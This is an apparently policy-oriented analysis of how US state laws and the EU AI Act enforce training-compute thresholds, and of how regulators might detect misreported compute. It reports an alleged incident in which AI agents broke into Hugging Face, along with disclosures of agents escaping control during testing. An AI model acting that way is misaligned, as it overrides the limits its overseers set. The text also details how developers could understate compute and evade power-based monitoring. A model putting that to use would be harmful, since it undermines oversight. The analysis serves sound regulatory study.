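An earlier version of SB 53 allowed penalties of up to $10 million, scaled to the violation. Amendments in early September 2025 replaced these with the single $1 million maximum, one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The amendments also dropped the independent audits planned from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. A developer with revenue of $200 million, which could have faced a $10 million penalty under the earlier version, therefore no longer faced any. The committee called the result much more lenient than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, which would have tied some fines to the cost of training compute.

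The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected to the reduced figure, arguing that a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error" was excessive and could punish developers acting in good faith. They wanted enforcement to focus on material failures and asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. The final law has no such period. If it did, a developer could understate its compute, wait to see whether anyone noticed, publish the missing documents within 60 days of being caught, and pay nothing. The groups' concern about paperwork errors is more reasonable, but the law already partly addresses it by basing the amount of the fine on severity.

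The same groups criticised the focus on large companies, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that small companies can build influential and potentially risky models. This is a fair criticism of the penalty clause, since a start-up's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing that it would make large developers publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, with monetary penalties for breaking them. Without such a law, it said, competition could give developers growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Penalties reduce that pressure only if they exceed what an unscrupulous competitor saves by hiding a model, and a $1 million penalty often will not.

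New York's maximums fell by the same proportion, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Cooley. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected to the duties rather than the size of the fines, and DWT quotes her objection that the bill would impose broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". The lower figures seem to have come from the decision to follow California's law. For a company with $10 million to gain, the reduction raised the break-even probability for a first violation from 100% to 1,000%.

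New York also replaced the spending test that determined which developers face penalties with a revenue test. The original Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, including at least one model costing more than $5 million. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could meet that test but avoid penalties under the new one.

### Enforcement so far

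By early December 2026, there was no sign that California had sought a penalty under SB 53. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had violated the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it was confident in its compliance.

California's largest case so far relies on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its internal policies. Similar conduct could violate SB 53 if it concerned catastrophic risk or a published framework, but the complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public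 nuisance law.

The choice may reflect what a court can order, since SB 53's penalty clause offers only a capped fine. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, an order to stop the alleged practices, and the surrender of any profits from them. In a compute case, a developer would have to give up its profits from underreporting as well as pay a fine, which would make underreporting much less attractive.

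The lawsuit also suggests how hard it is to get facts from an unwilling developer. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. According to Xinhua, OpenAI did tell investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. Investigators can also subpoena compute records, but they first need a reason to suspect that a developer has crossed the threshold.

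New York is still preparing to enforce the RAISE Act. Its oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Governor Hochul said then that the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", so the office may be willing to use its rulemaking power broadly. The office opened registration on 10 November, and large frontier developers must register by 1 January (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week after registration opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

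### Illinois and federal pre-emption

Illinois is the third state with a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier*, a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes it as inspired by California's, so it probably uses a similar compute threshold and leaves developers to classify themselves.

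The federal government could still override (pre-empt) all three laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. In March 2026, the White House urged Congress to pre-empt state laws, including those on AI development. DWT considers the California and New York laws prime targets. But an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Cooley advises developers that both laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act.

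In November 2025, a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposed a pre-emption clause proposed for Congress's annual defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Transformer's comparison of three more recent federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI draft, found that none would override stronger state laws.

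The possibility of pre-emption weakens deterrence. A developer that expects Congress to override SB 53 before a case reaches judgment will think it is less likely to pay a penalty, and may decide it can safely leave a model undeclared in the meantime.

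## Protection for good-faith estimates

The laws in Europe and the United States all give some protection to developers that unintentionally understate their training compute. The European Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin, California and New York exempt some reasonable statements made in good faith, and the main federal offences require willfulness. A company that wants to report a low figure can try to use the same protections.

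### Why honest estimates differ

Suppose a company trains a model for 60 days on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In one of its examples, the European Commission gives the chip a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. At full speed, the run would total 5,000 × 5,184,000 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 = 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP. The total is about 1.03 × 10^25 at 40% utilisation and about 0.97 × 10^25 at 38%. The model reaches the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at about 39%, so an error of two percentage points in the utilisation estimate can make a model above the threshold appear to be below it, or the reverse.

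Utilisation is hard to predict that precisely. Erben and colleagues estimate it at 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to move through memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Developers can narrow the range with test runs, but they can't predict every hardware failure. At 40% utilisation, losing a day and a half of the 60 days would bring the total below the threshold.

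An estimate can also be wrong because it uses the wrong peak speed. Chips can store numbers in shorter formats, and an 8-bit format typically doubles the peak speed of a 16-bit one. The Commission counts operations in all formats equally. If the chips in the example ran in 8-bit format for a fifth of the time, still at 40% utilisation, the true total would be 1.23 × 10^25, but an engineer who used the 16-bit speed throughout would report 1.03 × 10^25. When a chip handles both formats at once and nobody can separate the work, Erben and colleagues recommend using the faster speed for everything, which may overstate the total.

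Other errors push the figure up. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, and the Commission lets them leave this repeated work out. Repeating every forward pass adds about two operations per parameter to the usual six, so an engineer who includes the repeated work will get a figure about a third higher.

The formula based on parameters and tokens avoids some of these problems, but it ignores extra computation that grows with the length of the texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result of 3.8 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The gap between the two methods is often much larger. Across 23 pairs of estimates compiled by the research group Epoch AI, they differed by a factor of about 1.4, with wide variation, and Erben and colleagues warn that the factor can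 reach 2. A developer with its own logs should do better, but a gap of 20% or 30% is not in itself a sign of dishonesty.

### What to count

Developers can also disagree about which operations belong in the total. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. Providers should include:

- all compute that directly updates the model's parameters;
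- the forward passes that generate private synthetic data (training examples written by a model), including examples the provider later discards;
- the training of any existing models whose weights the provider merges, averages or uses as a starting point.

They need not include:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and other purely diagnostic work;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which help only through what people learn from them;
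- the training of parent models used in distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an existing one;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

Some of these distinctions are hard to apply. A provider that generates 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best 10 should count the compute for all 100, but if it abandons the whole batch as a failed experiment, it counts none. A provider that keeps a few examples from a disappointing batch could plausibly argue for either treatment, and the choice might determine whether a model near the threshold crosses it.

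The exclusions also give developers lawful ways to stay below 10^25 FLOP. A company can train a parent model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and distil it into a smaller one with 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the parent's training does not count towards the smaller model's total. The compute used to generate private training data for the smaller model with the parent does count.

The Commission also defines training compute in two ways. A provider needs the cumulative total, including compute used to generate synthetic data, to determine whether a model has systemic risk. For a model without systemic risk, training compute means only the operations that directly update the parameters. A provider could correctly record 0.9 × 10^25 operations under the narrow definition while the cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^25. A provider that checked only the narrow figure would wrongly conclude that it had nothing to notify.

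Specialists the Commission recruited to advise it disagreed with some of its choices. Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic data, although they acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists its generation among the activities that count. When a developer combines existing models, they would by default count only the largest component. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each and combined into one larger model would therefore count as 10^25 FLOP, compared with 10^26 under the Commission's approach. A developer that relied on these experts' study instead of the guidelines would underreport the total by a factor of ten.

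### How much the 30% margin allows

The European Commission lets providers choose any method for estimating training compute, as long as the result is, in their "best judgement", accurate within an overall margin of 30% "of the reported estimate". The Commission says it allows this margin because precise figures are hard to get, for example before training is complete. It also expects providers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

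The margin is 30% of the reported figure R, so the true total can lie between 0.7R and 1.3R. A report of 0.97 × 10^25 therefore covers true totals up to 1.26 × 10^25, including one of 1.25 × 10^25. In the H100 example, a developer would make this error by assuming 38% utilisation when the true value was 49%. A report just under the threshold covers true totals up to 1.3 × 10^25.

Because the margin is 30% of the reported figure, a report can be at most 23% below the true total (1/1.3 ≈ 0.77). If the Commission had set the margin at 30% of the true total, a report just below 10^25 FLOP would have been within the margin for a model trained with 1.42 × 10^25 FLOP.

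The Act's presumption depends on the actual amount of compute, so the margin does not raise the threshold. A model trained with 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the presumption whatever its provider estimated. Providers must still keep tracking compute, so the margin is easier to justify for an early estimate than for the same figure repeated after training, when the provider can measure most of the inputs. But the Commission mentions early estimates only as an example, so a provider could try to claim the margin later as well.

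These rules appear unchanged since July 2025. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025 and lists no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but these dates are probably mistakes, not signs of a revision. The Commission has said it will review the guidelines as experience accumulates and may amend or withdraw them.

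### Choosing the low end

Suppose a company's engineers think the most likely total is 1.15 × 10^25 and are confident that it is no higher than 1.26 × 10^25, but management reports 0.97 × 10^25. Management sincerely believes this figure is within 30% of the truth, so on a literal reading it has met the Commission's condition.

That reading should fail. The margin exists because precise figures are hard to obtain, and this company already has a better figure than the one it reported. An estimate is normally the value its author thinks most likely, whereas management picked 0.97 × 10^25 for its legal consequences. Whatever "judgement" means, the Act also requires notification when the provider knows that the model will pass the threshold, and the Commission takes this to include cases where the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to pass it. A company whose engineers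 expect 1.15 × 10^25 meets that test whatever figure it reports.

Proving what the company believed is much harder, because it can lower its estimate from 1.15 to 0.97 without inventing any numbers. It can take utilisation from its slowest test run, treat a doubtful batch of synthetic data as a failed experiment, and assume a few extra days of hardware failures. Each choice is defensible alone. The company can also calculate the total by both methods and document only the lower result, since the Commission accepts either method.

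The best evidence of bad faith would be another company document, such as a budget or investor presentation, that assumed a higher total than the company reported. A pattern of underestimates across several models would also help. If honest errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of underestimating five models in a row is 1 in 32. Such a run would be suspicious but not conclusive, because one faulty measuring tool could also produce it.

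Some summaries omit the provider's judgement. Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* describes the condition as accuracy within a 30% margin. Under that version, a deliberate understatement would pass if the true total was 29% above the reported figure, and a careful estimate would fail if the true total was 35% above it. The Commission's wording is fairer to careful providers, but it makes enforcement depend on evidence of what the provider believed.

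### Whether the guidelines are a safe harbour

The guidelines are weaker than a safe harbour, which is a rule that shields a company from a penalty if it meets stated conditions. They are not binding on providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also do not guarantee that a provider within the margin will avoid a fine.

The Commission's guidelines offer considerable protection against the Commission itself. It has said it will base its enforcement on them, and *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, its overview for companies, repeats that they "will guide enforcement". In a 2005 cartel case, *Dansk Rørindustri*, the Court held that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will set fines. If it then departs from those rules without good reason, it may breach the principles of equal treatment and legitimate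 expectations. A provider that followed the 30% rule and documented its work could make a similar argument.

A provider could also argue that it was not negligent. Fines require intention or negligence, so an honest and careful provider would be safe from them even without an error margin. The published margin indicates how much precision the Commission expects, and a provider that meets it has good evidence of proper care.

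This protection covers only fines, so a provider that honestly underestimated its compute must still do the evaluations and risk assessments it missed. The Court could decide that the guidelines are too generous, and they do not bind national authorities, foreign regulators or investors. Private legal advice is a poor substitute for the guidelines, since in *Schenker*, a 2013 cartel case, the Court held that relying on a lawyer's mistaken advice does not spare a company a fine.

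### The same three cases under each rule

California and New York protect a developer's statements if they are made in good faith and are reasonable under the circumstances. Good faith depends on what the developer believed, but reasonableness is an objective standard that a sincere but careless developer can fail. Federal prosecutors must prove a willful falsehood, so a merely unreasonable belief is not a crime.

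Suppose a company's true total is 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP and it arrives at 0.97 × 10^25, for one of three reasons:

- Honest error: its measuring software missed some operations, and reasonable checks did not reveal the fault.
- Careless error: nobody read the counting rules, so it left out 0.28 × 10^25 FLOP of private synthetic data.
- Strategic low estimate: its engineers believed the total was 1.25 × 10^25, and management chose low inputs until the result fell below the threshold.

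The example for the American rules uses figures ten times larger. The state exception covers only certain public statements, so in the state example the company also announces that its model is too small to cause a catastrophe. In the federal example, the company gives its figure in reply to a government survey that defines what to count.

| Case | EU margin | State good-faith exception | Federal willfulness requirement |
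|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Careless error | Unclear | Not protected | Protected |
| Strategic low estimate | Not protected, but hard to prove | Not protected | Not protected, but hardest to prove |

The careless case is unclear in the EU because the error is small enough to fall within the Commission's margin. The Commission refers to an *overall* margin, which suggests that it covers all sources of error together, including a forgotten category. But a company that never read the rules has hardly used its best judgement. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it was before August 2026, when, according to Mätzler, the AI Office took a very cooperative approach. The Commission could reasonably call the omission negligent.

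Federal law does not punish the same carelessness, but it may punish deliberate ignorance. The Supreme Court explained in *Global-Tech* (2011) that courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it. A manager who suspects that the total is above the threshold and orders staff not to calculate it is therefore at risk. To punish the strategic estimate, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company did not believe its own figure. A survey that asked for the company's "best estimate" would help, because a lower figure would then be a false statement about what the company believed.

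The state exception distinguishes the three cases best, but it doesn't cover missing documents, which are the usual violation when a large developer wrongly places its model below the threshold. All three companies would therefore face the same $1 million maximum penalty in California for a missing transparency report. A better rule would apply the exception to the developer's decision that its model is below the threshold, so that a developer with a reasonable, documented estimate would owe no penalty for the missing report.

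### How generous the protection should be

Protecting good-faith estimates makes companies more willing to be candid. The Commission wants providers to write down their uncertainties, but if any error found later leads to a fine, a note that the total "could reach 1.1 × 10^25" could be used against the provider. Without protection, lawyers would tell engineers to record only one number, and regulators would lose the information they need to tell mistakes from lies.

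Protecting good-faith estimates also reduces defensive filings. Suppose a company's best estimate is 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, with a standard error of 10%. If errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true total exceeds the 10^25 threshold is about 13%. If the law fined companies for such errors however careful they had been, many would notify just to be safe, or train smaller models than they had planned. The AI Office would then spend time on models that probably fall outside the systemic-risk class. Fining honest companies also weakens deterrence, as Kaplow and Shavell's model shows.

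The objection is that a company could exploit a known margin by training with up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and still reporting a figure below the threshold. At 40% utilisation, the 5,000 H100 chips reach 10^25 FLOP after 58.5 days and 1.3 × 10^25 after 76 days, so the margin allows about two and a half weeks of extra training. An honest competitor that trains for the same 76 days has to notify and take on the heavier duties.

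Lawmakers could offset the margin allowed for good-faith estimates by lowering the threshold to 0.77 × 10^25, so that a company that underreports by the full margin would still be covered at a true total of 10^25. But honest companies with totals between 0.77 × 10^25 and 10^25 would then have duties that were not meant for them.

The margin matters less at the frontier. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, developers move from 1 to 1.3 times the threshold in about two months, and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is too far above the threshold for the margin to matter. Smaller developers that train a single model close to the threshold gain the most from it. Because honest estimates can differ widely, a margin of about 30% seems defensible for estimates made before training, but it is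 harder to defend once the developer has complete logs.

### Possible repairs

Providers could report a range instead of one number. Erben and colleagues recommend giving results from both methods and the shortest and longest planned durations of the run. In the H100 example at 40% utilisation, a plan of 55 to 65 days gives a range of 0.94 to 1.11 × 10^25. A regulator could see from this range that the model might pass the threshold, which would not be clear from a single figure of 0.97 × 10^25.

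They also suggest combining the two methods through the harmonic mean, which is 2ab/(a + b) for results a and b. If the hardware method gives 0.97 × 10^25 and the parameter method gives 1.25 × 10^25, the harmonic mean is 1.09 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. The company could no longer simply pick the lower result. To bring the combined figure down to the threshold, it would have to reduce the hardware estimate to 0.83 × 10^25, which is harder to justify. One drawback is that the harmonic mean is closer to the lower result. For 0.7 and 1.4 × 10^25, it is 0.93 × 10^25, while the ordinary average is 1.05 × 10^25.

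Regulators could make a range more useful by requiring notification whenever its upper end crosses the threshold. The Commission has not said how probable a crossing must be to count as "reasonably likely". A company that expects 38% utilisation, with a standard error of two percentage points, has roughly a 30% chance of exceeding 39% and so passing 10^25, but it is unclear whether that chance meets the standard.

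With an upper-bound rule and a 30% margin, any estimate above 0.77 × 10^25 would require notification. A provider with measurements accurate to 5% would have to notify only above 0.95 × 10^25, which would give providers a reason to measure more precisely. Some companies might claim more precision than they have, but a company that claimed 5% accuracy and whose estimate turned out to be 29% too low would find the error hard to justify.

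This differs from lowering the threshold because providers could file a short notice without taking on the systemic-risk duties, which would still depend on the true total. The notices would give the AI Office a list of models near the threshold. A general duty to report possible crossings would probably require amending the Act. Until then, the Office could ask individual providers for their ranges through requests for information.

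Companies also need a reason to correct mistakes they find later. Article 101 does not specify a lower fine for doing so. On its overview page, the European Commission tells providers to submit documents through a secure platform called EU SEND. The page lists what to send, such as notifications and incident reports, but has no separate category for correcting an earlier estimate. The Commission does publish leniency terms for cartel cases, and the first company to reveal a secret cartel can avoid its entire fine. In the United States, correcting a lie afterwards is not a defence under the federal false-statements statute, although prosecutors may decide not to bring charges.

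A leniency rule for training compute could waive the fine if a provider corrects its figure within, say, 30 days of discovering the error and before the regulator asks about it. The second condition would avoid the main flaw in the 60-day correction period that California's trade groups proposed.

A company could abuse the leniency rule by choosing when to "discover" an error. If it deliberately understated its training compute, saved €10 million in compliance costs over a year, and then corrected the figure without paying anything, it would keep the €10 million. The rule should therefore require the company to do the safety work it missed, hand over the records behind both figures, and repay whatever it saved. Repayment would take only money that an honest company should have spent anyway, while leaving a dishonest one with no gain from the delay except the head start. The full fine would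 still apply if the records showed that the company had known the true total when it reported the lower one.

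## How likely misreporting is to be detected

A developer pays a penalty for misreporting only if four things happen. Someone suspects that a compute figure is wrong or missing, the regulator investigates, the investigators find enough proof, and the regulator imposes a penalty instead of settling for a corrected figure. The probability p of paying a penalty is therefore a product:

p = s · i · e · d

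The probability that a violator is penalised, p, is s × i × e × d, where s is the probability that the violation raises suspicion, i the probability that suspicion leads to an investigation, e the probability that the investigation finds enough evidence, and d the probability that the regulator then decides to penalise. If each is 50%, p is 6.25%. If each is 70%, p is 24%, so a regulator can be fairly good at every step and still penalise few violators. For p to reach 50%, each step would have to succeed about 84% of the time. Improving the weakest step can raise p the most. Raising a step from 20% to 40% doubles p, while raising one from 80% to 100% increases p by only a quarter.

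Research on corporate fraud gives a rough idea of how often wrongdoing is detected. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds normally come to light. The paper compares former clients of Arthur Andersen, the audit firm that collapsed in 2002, with other companies. The former clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, so any fraud in them was more likely to surface. The estimate is for listed companies with audited accounts. Nobody audits compute figures in this way, so the detection rate for misreported compute is probably lower.

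### The developer's own records

The best evidence of training compute is in the developer's logs, which the AI Office can request and American investigators can subpoena.

If a developer reports both a hardware-based and a parameter-based estimate, the regulator can compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That test is loose enough to miss a company that reports 0.97 × 10^25 FLOP when the true total is 5 × 10^25, even if it falsified only one of the two estimates, because the gap would be only about a factor of five. A stricter test could flag honest companies, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

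A dishonest company can also make the two estimates agree. Suppose a model with 200 billion parameters took 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The company can support a figure of 0.97 × 10^25 by stating a utilisation of 38% instead of 49%, and 8.1 trillion training tokens instead of 10.4 trillion. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates would not detect fraudulent reporting, because the regulator has only the company's own inputs. Direct verification would require access to the hardware.

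Raw logs are harder to falsify than a summary because they have to match invoices, saved copies of the model and messages between engineers. Reported compute can also be compared with energy use, which the AI Act already requires providers to document. *Estimation*, a guide by the research group Epoch AI to estimating figures that developers don't publish, calculates a training cluster's power draw by multiplying the number of chips by the power of each chip, a factor of 1.82 for the rest of the server and about 1.08 for cooling and other overheads. For 5,000 H100 chips at 700 watts each, this gives 6.9 megawatts, or about 9.9 gigawatt-hours over 60 days. An electricity bill for 13 gigawatt-hours would suggest that the chips ran for longer than the company stated or also did other work. The bill would be much less useful for detecting a false utilisation figure.

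### Cloud records and the Danish tax experiment

Cloud companies hold records that the developer doesn't control. This could matter a lot because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Erben and colleagues judge it technically feasible for cloud companies to report large training runs to a regulator, since these companies already collect much of the necessary data for billing and performance monitoring.

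Billing records mainly set an upper limit on training compute. In the example of 5,000 H100 chips running for 60 days, the cloud company knows that the chips could have performed at most 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP. At a utilisation between 20% and 60%, the total could be from 0.5 to 1.5 × 10^25, so the company can't tell from the bill alone whether the model passed 10^25. More detailed data on network traffic and chip activity would narrow the range, but a developer could still split its work between several cloud companies.

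The law is a bigger obstacle. Erben and colleagues find that the AI Act gives no clear authority to demand cloud records for this purpose, and about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest a voluntary scheme in which developers ask their cloud companies to confirm their figures. If most honest developers took part, a developer's refusal would at least be a reason to ask questions.

The best evidence for the value of such records comes from income tax. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority, which thoroughly audited a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Taxpayers understated their income by about 0.3% where employers and banks had already reported it to the authority, and by roughly 40% where only the taxpayer reported it.

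The following year, the authority sent letters to randomly chosen employees warning of a 50% or 100% chance of an audit. The letters raised self-reported income, and the 100% warning raised it more, but they had no noticeable effect on income that third parties had reported. If the AI Office announced that it would check compute figures, and developers believed it, reporting might similarly improve at little cost.

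Compute figures today resemble income that only the taxpayer reports. A standing reporting duty on cloud companies would make them more like income that a third party also reports, though not fully. An employer knows exactly what it paid, but a cloud company may know the chip-hours without knowing which of them count towards a particular model. Google and Meta also own much of their hardware, so the report on that hardware would come from another department of the same company. The Danish figure of 40% is not a forecast for AI developers, which are large organisations with lawyers and many people who could witness misreporting.

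Cloud companies could also identify customers who rent enough chips to train a model above the threshold, much as banks identify their customers to prevent money laundering. Erben and colleagues discuss this along with a register of large computing clusters. The 2023 US executive order covered clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 FLOP per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips. A register with that limit would miss a cluster of 5,000 chips like the one in the example, which can pass the European threshold in two months.

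### Estimates from outside

Researchers already estimate the training compute of models whose developers say little about it. Epoch AI uses reports about the developer's chips or the model's architecture when it can find them. Otherwise, it compares the model's scores on standard tests with those of models whose compute is known. It fits a curve relating score to compute for each test, uses the curve to estimate the model's compute from its score, and combines the estimates.

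Epoch AI grades its estimates by their 90% confidence intervals. A "confident" estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the probability that a model really is above 10^25 FLOP is:

| Outside estimate | Within a factor of 3 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 31 |
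|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^25 | 61% | 55% | 53% |
| 5 × 10^25 | 99% | 87% | 78% |

Even an outside estimate with Epoch AI's best grade is little better than chance at showing whether a model just above the threshold has crossed it, but an outside estimate for a model at five times the threshold gives the regulator a good reason to investigate. However, Epoch AI normally gives its best grade when the developer has published the figures itself, so an estimate based on false figures from the developer can also receive that grade.

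Test scores can also mislead because a distilled model can perform far better than its own training compute would suggest. Erben and colleagues recommend investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Some of those will belong to developers that lied and some to developers that used distillation or better algorithms.

Epoch AI also estimates the largest developers' computing capacity. At the end of 2025, it estimates, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.2 million. At 40% utilisation, that capacity could perform 10^25 FLOP in about four hours. OpenAI can clearly cross the threshold, but its capacity doesn't show which models did, because developers also use their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Capacity estimates would be more informative for smaller developers, whose clusters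 may be too small to cross it, but Epoch AI's explorer covers only five of the largest.

### How outsiders caught Volkswagen

Outsiders exposed the best-known recent case of false technical reporting. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen fitted its American diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, was not looking for fraud when it paid West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on the road with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the legal limit and another at 5 to 20 times, while the third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

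The researchers presented their results in spring 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but regulators retested them in 2015 and found that emissions were still too high. The regulators then withheld approval of the 2016 models. In August 2015, a Volkswagen employee told Californian officials about the software, against instructions from superiors, and the company formally admitted using it in September. The deception had lasted more than six years, and the regulators needed well over a year to obtain an admission after they first became suspicious.

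The case supports the idea that outsiders can raise suspicions, which regulators then need legal leverage to prove. But training compute is harder for outsiders to measure than car emissions. Anyone can buy a car and test its exhaust, and the illegal software stays in the car as evidence. A finished AI model has no record of its training compute, so outsiders can only infer it. The cars were also far over the limit, whereas a developer that misreports may be only 20% over, which is much less than the error in an outside estimate.

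### Monitoring chips through their power supply

Several researchers are trying to verify computation without relying on the developer's records. Much of their 2026 work measures the electricity chips draw, since every operation uses energy and a meter on the power cable can be outside the developer's control. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They could distinguish training from non-AI work and from inference (running a finished model) with 97% accuracy, including on models not used to develop the method.

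A regulator is more likely to get a meter at the entrance to a data centre than on every chip. Training may be visible even there, because the chips alternate about once a second between calculating at high power and exchanging results at lower power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that tracks this cycle as its speed changes. It detected at least 96% of unconcealed training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute observations. An operator could sometimes evade it, but usually only by doing a lot of extra computing. All the data were simulated, so the method still needs testing in a real data centre.

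*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) compared a chip's current with a recording of permitted work. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the short time windows that contained prohibited training, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate is typical, a single monitor would raise about 1,000 false alarms a year. The method also relies on the operator being honest when the recording is made, because a corrupted recording can make the monitor miss training without any sign of a fault.

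These methods detect *whether* chips are training a model, which would help to enforce a ban or find a secret training run. A developer near a compute threshold trains models openly, so the regulator needs to know how much compute it used. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) address that question in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* by calculating β, the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could do in the same period.

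The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies, for example with the number format and the chip's voltage. Suppose a machine can do 200 operations and its owner declares 100, each of which might cost between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. An inspector must accept any reading up to 150 units. If the declared work actually costs 100, the owner has 50 units left for hidden operations. At 1 unit each, that is 50 operations, so β is 50/200, or 0.25. In general, the energy limit is

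β ≤ h · (r₂ − r₁) / r₀ + ΔE / (r₀ · C)

where h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, r₁ and r₂ are the lowest and highest energy cost of a declared operation, r₀ is the lowest cost of a hidden one, ΔE is the uncertainty about energy for cooling and other overheads, and C is the machine's capacity in operations. Hidden work must also fit into the time that declared work leaves free, so β can't exceed γ(1 − h), where γ is the speed of the hidden work's number format relative to the declared one. The smaller limit applies.

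Kimpson and colleagues used measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to put β at 1.16 in the worst case. It can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. The worst-case assumptions may not all hold at once, but β was still 0.41 for a schedule they designed to match the expected energy use. When they gave the inspector more powers, such as re-running the declared work, β fell to as little as 0.059.

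The cluster of 5,000 H100s has a capacity of 2.56 × 10^25 FLOP over 60 days. If these values held for it, a β of 0.41 would allow 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden computation, which is more than the European threshold, and a β of 0.059 would allow 0.15 × 10^25 FLOP. Power readings could therefore support a compute figure only in combination with other checks.

### Re-running work and accounting for every chip

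*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) divides verification into checking that declarations of compute use are accurate and checking that no use is undeclared. Both are necessary because a developer can report one training run accurately and omit another.

An inspector could check declared work by repeating part of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes re-running samples in a data centre that both sides trust. If 5% of the declared steps were false, re-running 20 randomly chosen steps would find at least one false step 64% of the time, and re-running 60 would find one 95% of the time. But underreporting usually involves leaving steps out, and re-running genuine steps doesn't directly reveal the missing ones. If a developer left out a round of fine-tuning, the inspector might notice that the declared steps don't lead to the released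 model. If it left out the compute used to generate synthetic training data, the declared steps would still lead to that model.

Accounting for all of a developer's chips could reveal omissions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a developer verify every workload in its data centres and show that the total matches their capacity, to prove that it trained no model above a threshold. In the example, the cluster provides 300,000 chip-days in 60 days. A company that attributes 230,000 to the model would have to show what the other 70,000 were used for.

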